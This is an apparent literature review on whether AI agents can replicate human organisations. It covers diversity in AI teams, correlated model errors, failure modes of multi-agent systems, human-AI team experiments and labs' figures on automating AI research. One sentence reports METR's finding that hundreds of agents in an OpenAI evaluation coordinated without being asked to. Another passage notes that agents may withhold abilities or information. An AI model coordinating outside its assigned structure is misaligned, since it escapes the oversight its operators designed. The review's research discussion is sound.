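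Singer and Garzino Demo focus more on differences between machines. They argue that varied groups explore more ideas, consider unpopular ones for longer, and can let some members take risks while others check the results. Among people, disagreement also causes coordination problems and personal friction. AI systems don't take offence and can explore rival ideas in parallel, so Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to get the benefits of disagreement, with the computing power required as the main drawback.

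However, removing bad feeling from a disagreement doesn't settle who is right. If five AI systems propose five explanations, something has to choose between them or spend the resources to test them all. Choosing well may require knowledge the systems lack. A group that keeps pursuing every unpopular idea can also take too long to reach a conclusion, as Zollman found with stubborn scientists.

Singer and Garzino Demo don't think a single model can get all these benefits by acting as its own critic, because the critic will usually share the gaps in the model's training. They prefer groups that include models with different training data and designs. But they say one model can gain real diversity if its copies receive different instructions, such as to reason like an economist or a political theorist. These claims are compatible if instructions change how a model uses its knowledge but can't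 supply knowledge it lacks.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more a uniform group can achieve than its members could alone, even when those members get different instructions. They say that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from specialists who complement one another. AI groups today often gain from parallel work, but their specialisation is frequently superficial.

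### Which parts of a tax office a machine could take over

The arguments are stronger for some parts of an institution than for others. In a tax office, the replication claim is strongest for the statutes, forms and past rulings, which an AI system can use immediately because they are written down. But the staff may not follow the official procedures, just as Hutchins's crew did not.

An experienced inspector may also sense that a set of accounts is wrong without being able to say why. An AI system could learn to do the same from enough past audits. The records would be biased, though, because inspectors rarely find out about fraud in the returns they didn't audit. The system could correct this by auditing some returns at random, which would require cooperation from the office and the taxpayers. Here Vinding is right that know-how comes from trial and error, but a machine can learn that way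 too, as Sotala argues. They disagree about how long it would take and how much access the machine would need.

Finally, a tax demand has force only because taxpayers and courts recognise the tax office's authority. An AI system cannot gain that authority through practice or by being copied, just as a human accountant would not gain it by knowing more tax law than anyone in the office.

### What would count against each position

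A fair test of whether AI can replicate an organisation would give a group of AI agents the records and tools of a human organisation and a year to practise. People would do only what the law required. If the AI organisation still did much worse than the human one, and recovered only when experienced staff came back, that would count against the claim that AI can replicate it. Failure in the first week would not count against the claim, because a new human workforce would probably fail then too.

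If the AI organisation matched the human one for years, including through emergencies nobody had planned for, that would count against the dependence claim. This would hold even if the AI organisation still used inherited knowledge, since even a lone navigator does that. Vinding makes a riskier prediction. He would be wrong about the bottlenecks if AI research kept accelerating for years without a matching rise in chip production or energy.

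The case for mixed societies would weaken if AI-only organisations regularly did better than mixed ones at the same work. Singer and Garzino Demo's position would weaken if varied groups of models did no better on hard problems than copies of the best model given the same computing budget. Patel's position would weaken if copies that shared everything they learned kept repeating one another's mistakes, or if they coordinated no better than employees who rely on reports and meetings.

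Each of these comparisons must count all the human help the AI receives, including the engineer who quietly restarts a stuck agent and the manager who rejects its worst proposals. But it should not count everyone who contributed to the AI's training, just as nobody counts the schoolteachers of a tax office's employees as part of its staff.

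## Experiments with AI models and teams of AI agents

The benefit of using a team of AI agents instead of one depends partly on how much the agents differ, and engineers can make them differ in three ways. They can use random sampling, in which chance partly determines each word, so the same model gives different answers to the same instructions. They can also give copies of a model different instructions, telling one to act as a critic and another as an economist. Or they can combine models that different companies trained, on different data or with different designs. In experiments since 2025, all three methods have produced less variety than the number of agents would suggest.

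### Repeated answers from one model

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests that real users had typed into a chatbot, such as a request for a short description of a slim iPhone case. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. To compare the answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity score above 0.8. When 25 of the models wrote metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

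*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 is less alarming than it looks, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and style, whatever ideas they contain. Among answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was still about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs in the original study. The models therefore repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

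Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the metaphors for time by content. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90% of the answers from the original study that its researchers shared with them. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some online, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

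Their 15 models included some from 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the earlier study. That average also covers older models such as GPT-4o, so it could hide an improvement in the newest models.

Random sampling can still help a team that is looking for rare answers. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of producing the river. Ten runs then have an 89% chance of producing at least one other answer. But if the team takes a vote, the river will almost certainly win.

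### Giving copies different instructions

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. All five increased the measured variety in most comparisons. Among answers whose idea a language model could identify, the most effective instructions reduced the share using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%.

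The number of ideas changed much less. By a measure that gives little weight to rare ideas, it rose from 3.3 to 4.0 per topic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers with no identifiable idea roughly doubled, so some of the new variety may come from unclear answers. The researchers didn't test the quality of the answers.

In terms of Hong and Page's ring, the instructions seem to have changed the order of the steps more than their lengths, since they evened out how often existing ideas appeared without clearly adding new ones. But metaphors are a poor substitute for research problems, and a copy instructed to search a different database would get information that the others lack.

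### Debate inside one model

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working often reads like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with related models not trained to reason this way, on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Another language model counted four features of conversation in the text: questions with answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. After allowing for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective.

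In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to reword a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. Its reasoning included a suggestion to write "deep-seated" hatred, followed by an objection that the original sentence didn't include that idea.

These exchanges could be a by-product of good reasoning, so Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether they affect accuracy. They took a smaller model that engineers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model then tried 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One example is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, which has the solution

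$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32$$

Strengthening the pattern raised the share of puzzles solved from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered the share to 23.8%. Strengthening the pattern also increased all four features of conversation in the model's working and led the model to check its results more often.

This is good evidence that the pattern affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that conversation does. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen patterns instead, those associated with conversation improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than the others. Expressions of surprise may have helped mainly by prompting the model to check its sums, which people also do when they work alone.

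In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small model by rewarding correct answers in the right format, but not conversation. Over 250 rounds, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning. Attempts to reconcile the conflicts hardly increased, which suggests that one of the rival approaches displaced the others.

The researchers also prepared some copies with example dialogues and others with single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 rounds, the dialogue copies solved about 38% of the puzzles and the others 28%. With a different small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 rounds. A copy of the first model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up, so for that model the dialogues mostly saved training time.

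Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on this study, write that conversational structure causally accounts for the accuracy advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1. The experiments don't establish this, because they altered much smaller models and mostly used one kind of puzzle. For the full-sized models, the study reports only a statistical association between conversation and accuracy. Evans and colleagues also note that today's reasoning models produce a single conversation, without the hierarchy or division of labour of an effective group. The study therefore supports only a small part of the replication claim, since an institution also has roles, records and procedures.

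The puzzles also suit an internal critic especially well, because checking whether a sum comes to 32 requires no new information. Singer and Garzino Demo's objection, that a model's critic will usually have the same gaps in training as the model, matters more when catching an error takes information the model lacks. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, half of them through slips and half because it has learned something false. A critic that catches every slip but has learned the same falsehoods cuts the error rate to 10%, and adding a hundred more like it doesn't lower the rate further. On Hutchins's ship, the plotter could catch the bearing-taker's errors because he had a chart in front of him, whereas the voices in a model's working all draw on the same training and the same question.

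### Shared mistakes between different models

A critic from another company might not share the false beliefs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
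|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the HELM questions, comparing two models' answers would reveal a disagreement in only 40% of the cases where both were wrong. If the models picked at random among the wrong answers, the figure would be 67%.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

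Random choice is a weak baseline here, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers. Human experts would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly may appear to share an error. This would distort the figures most for accurate models, which make fewer real mistakes. The results are for models from 2025 and earlier.

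Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the work of others. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. The overestimates were especially large for models from the same company as the marking model. The method also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong. A team could therefore do worse with an outside critic than without one if the critic is less accurate than the team and can overrule it.

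The same researchers had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but others may have lost the chance that an employer with different judgment would interview them.

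The evidence for open-ended requests is less clear. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's models once wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. But the lower end of that range is close to the 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas.

These results suggest that mixing models adds less than the number of companies would imply, but it could still be worthwhile. The benefit depends on how often a second attempt succeeds where the first fails. Suppose the best available model fails on 20% of problems, and running it again solves a tenth of those. At least one run then succeeds on 82% of problems. If a different model makes the second attempt and solves three-tenths of the failures, the figure is 86%, even if that model is worse overall. In both cases, the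 team still has to recognise which answer is right.

The second model may also cost more to run, so measurements of similarity can't show whether a mixed team would beat copies of one model on the same computing budget.

### Where teams of agents gain and lose

Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Whether a collective does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

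- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system combines their results.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages directly with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other.

The study covered 260 combinations of team, task and model, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave the single agent and the teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so that a team couldn't do better simply by using more computation.

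| Task | Kind of team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These changes are relative, so if a single agent scored 30%, a gain of 80.8% would raise the score to 54% and a loss of 70% would lower it to 9%.

Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can work on at the same time. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, so an agent needs the whole history. A single agent has all of it, while team members have to summarise it for each other and lose some of it. Each member also has only a share of the budget. These smaller budgets also hurt teams on tasks that required many tools, because members had too little left after coordinating to use the tools well.

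Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already scored above about 45%, because there was less room to improve and coordination took as much work as before. Similarly, in experiments on human groups, teams helped on complex puzzles but not on simple ones. As models improve, a single agent will pass 45% on more of these tasks, so any advantage for teams will have to come from harder ones. The exact threshold may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from six sets of tasks and the researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The statistical model was better at comparing kinds of team, and correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back to test it.

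The teams also handled mistakes differently. By the researchers' measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because nobody checked each agent's work before it went into the final result. A coordinator reduced the factor to 4.4. This supports Seifert and Hutchins's view that checking depends on how people divide the work. But even the coordinated teams amplified errors, whereas the navigation crews corrected nearly all of theirs.

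The study compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computing power. An AI company that can afford more computers might choose a team to finish sooner, even where a single agent would use the computing power more efficiently.

### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 paper, Cemri and colleagues classified what goes wrong in such teams. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their scheme covers 1,642 records of runs by seven systems and divides the failures into 14 types. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies the scheme to teams that adapt their own structure, describes three broad classes:

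- Failures of design, in which an agent departs from its task or role, or the system has no rule for when to stop.
- Failures between agents, in which a conversation starts over, the work drifts off the task, or one agent ignores what another has told it.
- Failures of verification, in which the team checks its results badly or not at all.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as about 42%, 37% and 21%, from an analysis of more than 200 runs. These figures are probably out of date, since *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages in the latest revision of the scheme differ from those used earlier. A language model labelled the larger set of runs, so the counts also depend on how well it recognised each failure.

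Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough to prevent all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion to support a design that relies on redundancy and consensus. But a list of past failures can't show what better models would do. They might ignore fewer messages and check their work more carefully, and running the same teams again with stronger models would test this. Redundancy and consensus also do little about mistakes that the agents share.

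*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a few cases that show how a team's structure can cause errors when agents estimate probabilities. In one, an agent held the correct minority view but gave it up after the others criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The second case is an example of uncertainty absorption, which also occurred in NASA's reviews of the O-rings. The agents had no hierarchy of managers or launch schedule, which suggests that passing on conclusions without their evidence is enough to cause uncertainty absorption.

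The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied share a workspace and a central program that directs them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Some earlier problems, such as the loss of a shared conversation, disappear in this setting, but new ones appear. In some cases, a team never discovers that a member has a useful ability. Human groups avoid this through transactive memory, which agents could build by exchanging written summaries of their skills. But an agent that works for someone else may have reasons to keep its abilities or information private.

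In all these studies, engineers decided in advance that the agents would form a team. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated without being asked to. Tests that fix the team's form in advance could miss such behaviour, just as the Navy's official procedures did not show how the Palau's crew would reorganise when the gyrocompass failed.

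### Short tasks and lasting organisations

Most teams of AI agents in benchmarks exist for a single task. Someone else chooses the problem and defines success, and the agents stop when they submit an answer. A tax office, by contrast, has to keep records that its staff can use years later, replace people who leave, decide which cases are worth pursuing, and deal with taxpayers who don't want to cooperate.

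These differences could make AI teams look better or worse than they would be in a lasting organisation. A team that worked together for a year might learn which agent to trust with which job. It might also accumulate wrong entries in its shared records, and agents that joined later would have no reason to doubt them.

Short tests are particularly bad at showing how well a team corrects itself. Suppose one team gets each task right 99% of the time, and another makes just as many mistakes but catches nine out of ten, so it gets 99.9% right. On a benchmark of 200 separate tasks, the first team would make about two errors and the second usually none, a difference that could easily be luck. Now suppose the work consists of 100 steps, and an error in any of them ruins the result. The chances of success are

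$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$$

An organisation that lasts for years goes through far more than 100 steps, though it can repair some of its mistakes. In trials where AI agents run a shop for weeks or months, errors have more time to accumulate and the agents have more chances to correct them.

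## Controlled experiments on teams of people and AI

If advanced AI can act effectively only as part of human institutions, an AI system should do better work with people than alone. Testing this requires comparing people working with AI to the same AI working alone. Most experiments instead compare people who have AI with people who don't. This measures how much the AI helps the people, and it can help them a great deal even if they do worse with it than it would do alone.

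### An AI in place of a colleague at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The 2025 working paper gave the number as 776 because it left out 15 people with incomplete surveys. Participants spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as a need for a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair worked online and had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know which group a solution came from scored its quality from 1 to 10.

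| Arrangement | Average quality, in standard deviations above the first group | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations is about 10% on the experts' scale. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and the gap of 0.13 between them could easily be chance. On this task, AI helped about as much as a colleague from another department. It also seems to have supplied some of what that colleague would have known. Without AI, researchers working alone leaned toward technical solutions and commercial staff toward marketing ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared.

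But the pairs set a low standard. Picking the better of two solutions produced separately would give an expected gain of about 0.56 standard deviations, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, which is more than twice what the pairs gained by working together. The real gain would be smaller, because the experts' scores contain error and whoever picks will sometimes pick wrongly. The members of a pair were also mostly strangers, so they had little of the transactive memory that helped the groups in the radio experiments.

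Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI raised average quality by only 0.02, but the colleague may have mattered more for the best work. About 19 of the 126 pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth, compared with about 12 of the 155 individuals with AI. This difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People chose better among their ideas when they worked without AI. Everyone wrote down five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time and groups with AI about 37%, compared with 20% for a random pick. Dell'Acqua's team suggests that an assistant that tends to agree with its users may make them less critical, or that people know an idea less well when they didn't develop it themselves. The ideas produced with AI were better by enough to outweigh the poorer choices.

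The experiment shows that an AI can take a colleague's place for a day, but not whether the remaining person was necessary, because nobody tested the AI alone. The AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the solutions, so it might have scored nearly as well with someone who only typed in the problem. It is also possible that the solutions scored well mainly because of the participants' prompts and judgment.

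### People paired with an AI agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, used an agent that could act on shared work without waiting for a request, unlike the assistant at Procter & Gamble, which responded to prompts. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o, and gave each team 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, rewrite text, and choose or generate images, but only a human could submit a finished ad. Participants were told only afterwards what their partner was, though 94.5% of those working with an agent had recognised it as an AI.

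People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people in human pairs, counting half of a pair's ads for each member. The published totals work out to about 7.7 ads per human pair and about 5.8 per person with an agent, so a second person added more ads than the agent did but took up another person's time. Ju and Aral did not test people working alone, so they can't say how many ads a person would have made without a partner.

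People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs, and more of those messages were about the task. Human pairs spent more of their messages on rapport and encouragement. People with an AI partner also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, because they told the agent what to write instead.

Outside raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI ads also resembled each other more, much as repeated answers from one language model do. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. The two kinds of team did equally well, and the estimate is precise enough that their click rates are unlikely to differ by more than about 6%.

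In the human-AI teams, people who kept to the task made better ads, while in human pairs friendly conversation went with higher output. Ju and Aral take this to mean that working well with an AI requires different habits. But participants chose how to talk to their partners, and those who gave clear instructions may already have been better at the job.

### Combinations compared with the better of the two

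Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

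Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended on which did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that the combination beat people by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people.

The kind of task mattered too. Most of the experiments concerned decisions, such as whether an image shows a disease or a review is fake, and the combinations tended to fall short on these. MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers worked, reports that the average was positive for tasks in which people created something, such as text or images, though far fewer experiments tested these. FlexOS's *Human-AI Collaboration* gives that average as 0.19, without a margin of error.

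This analysis is now mainly of historical interest. According to the abstract on The Living Library, the studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of the AI systems were classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) built a version of their analysis that updates itself. AI agents found and read 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. That shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, though an auditing agent running on another company's model found no wrong averages or sample sizes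 in the 30 papers whose figures it checked.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the negative result comes from a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because it sets them against the higher of the two solo scores. If people and AI are equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably been lucky. With averages based on 50 results each, this luck raises the higher score by about 0.08 standard deviations, too little to explain the whole shortfall. The analysis also excludes work that hasn't been peer reviewed, so it probably includes few experiments with the strongest current models.

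*AutoAnalysis* suggests a reason why results differ between decision tasks and creative tasks. In decision tasks, the AI alone was clearly better than people alone, whereas in creative tasks they were about equal. The kind of task may therefore matter mostly because it affects whether people or the AI perform better. If so, the results for creative tasks could come to resemble those for decision tasks as models improve.

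### How a person can make good advice worse

Suppose an AI is right with probability $a$, and a person sees its answer before giving the final one. The person keeps a right answer with probability $f$ and turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $r$. Together they are right with probability

$$af + (1-a)r$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{r}{1-f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

An AI might be right 80% of the time on a task where a person working alone is right 60% of the time. If the person keeps 90% of the AI's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, together they are right 78% of the time. That is 18 percentage points better than the person alone and two points worse than the AI alone, so both averages in the meta-analyses can be true.

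Someone who accepted all of an AI's advice would match the AI's performance, so a team does worse than its AI only when the person overrules good advice. When the person is the stronger of the two, the danger is that they accept bad advice.

The condition also gets harder to meet as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the person must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the person must be more than 19 times as likely.

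In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on science, long documents, facts and deception to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model got 68.9% right, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have reached only 77.8%. The researchers' best method, which chose according to how confident each side was, reached 69.3%. It missed most of the questions on which the people could have corrected the model, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

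They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, less than one question lower on the 122-question test. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, they did not reliably do better than before.

The participants weren't experts. Specialists might have correctly answered more of the questions the model missed, while a stronger model would have missed fewer questions.

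### What would let a combination do better

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically, using how accurate the person and the AI are, how much their errors overlap, and how well each one's confidence tracks whether it is right. Different errors help only if someone can tell whose answer to trust. Hutchins's plotter met both conditions because he could check each bearing against the chart.

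Dividing the work avoids some of this difficulty, since neither side has to judge the other's answer to the same question. In the updated meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. Xu's team had the model split questions into parts and pass the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long documents but didn't change on detecting deception. The researchers suspect that dividing a conversation by topic hides the pattern that reveals a lie.

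Some combinations of people and AI do outperform either one alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared ways of deciding how much stock to order. People and a language model each received recommendations from a standard mathematical method. When people also saw the language model's proposal and made the final decision, they scored about 10% higher than the better of the two did without the other. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only three ordering problems.

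People and AI can also arrive at an answer that neither would have proposed alone, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out. The formula above doesn't cover this, because it applies only when the person just reviews the AI's answer. Such joint answers may be one reason why teams of people and AI have done better on creative tasks than on decisions.

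### Who has the last word

In most of these experiments, the person made the final decision. An employer who found that people were making the AI's answers worse could give the AI the final decision, or let people intervene only in the kinds of cases where they had a good record. The average shortfall is therefore partly a result of how researchers arranged the work, and doesn't show that people have nothing to contribute.

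The participants also had little time to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this limited the performance of many of the combinations. Someone who worked with the same system for a year and saw how its advice turned out might learn which mistakes it tends to make. They might also stop checking its advice, as the officers of the Royal Majesty stopped checking a satellite receiver that was nearly always right. A 40-minute experiment can't show which would happen. Frequent changes of model could also make what people had learned obsolete.

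The negative results are evidence against a strict version of the dependence claim, in which an AI needs a person beside it to make good decisions. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that it needs an institution, because Procter & Gamble supplied one in all four conditions. The company chose the problems, trained the participants in its usual methods, had its managers approve how experts would judge the solutions, and owned the factories that could make the winning product.

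## What frontier AI labs' records show about automating their research

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. They still choose the problems and judge the answers, as Procter & Gamble did, but here any work that AI takes over could also bring better AI sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) give figures on how far this automation has gone.

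### How an AI lab divides its work

OpenAI classifies its research with a scheme from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Researchers decide what to work on, design experiments, build code and datasets, run experiments, analyse results and communicate them. Someone also has to review new code, allocate computing power and approve the finished model for release. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. An idea improves the next model only if a test can detect the gain, the code works at full scale and somebody adds it to the main training run.

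Researchers at AI labs coordinate much of their work through artifacts. The code base stores methods that earlier researchers found useful. Run logs record the settings and results of each experiment, so a person or agent who wasn't there can work out why one failed. Test suites, which are collections of automatic checks, catch many mistakes before new code does damage. All of these are text, so AI agents can use them more easily than objects and gestures such as a greased thread or a sailor's pointing finger.

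The companies have published far more about some of these jobs than about others:

| Job | Who does it now | Published evidence on AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | People | Planning is a minimal share of agents' output (OpenAI) |
| Designing experiments | People and AI | Comparisons of Claude's next step with a researcher's (Anthropic) |
| Writing code | Mostly AI at Anthropic | Over 80% of merged lines (Anthropic) |
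| Reviewing code | AI and people | Share of past bugs an AI reviewer would have caught (Anthropic) |
| Running experiments | People and AI | More experiments per researcher, but no figure for AI's share (OpenAI) |
| Sharing out computing power | People | None |
| Interpreting results | People and AI | No separate figure |
| Approving release | People | None |

Code gets the most attention partly because lines of code are much easier to count than good decisions about which experiments should get computing power.

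### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to Anthropic's production code that the company can trace to Claude. It excludes scripts and experimental code, which Anthropic's leaders include when they estimate 90% or more. It is probably a little low, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. But it doesn't distinguish between code that Claude thought of and code that an engineer described in detail.

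Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research employees in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects this is also too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report from February, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

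Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole is much lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so an agent that makes no progress in eight hours adds as much to it as one that solves the problem in that time.

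Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the longest ones in OpenAI's definition of an intern, so the phrase "under human direction" in that definition covers a good deal of help. Human interns need help too, and the newest agents may need less than the average for those months.

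Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, and AI models did some of the grading. The companies also define the figures differently, so they don't show which company has automated more. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and several economists suggest that companies instead publish the shares of research spending that go to people, to experiments and to running AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

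### How well Claude does with a fixed goal

In one of the tests Anthropic uses to compare Claude with people, the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so these results don't mean a real training run would speed up as much.

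Another test concerned how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

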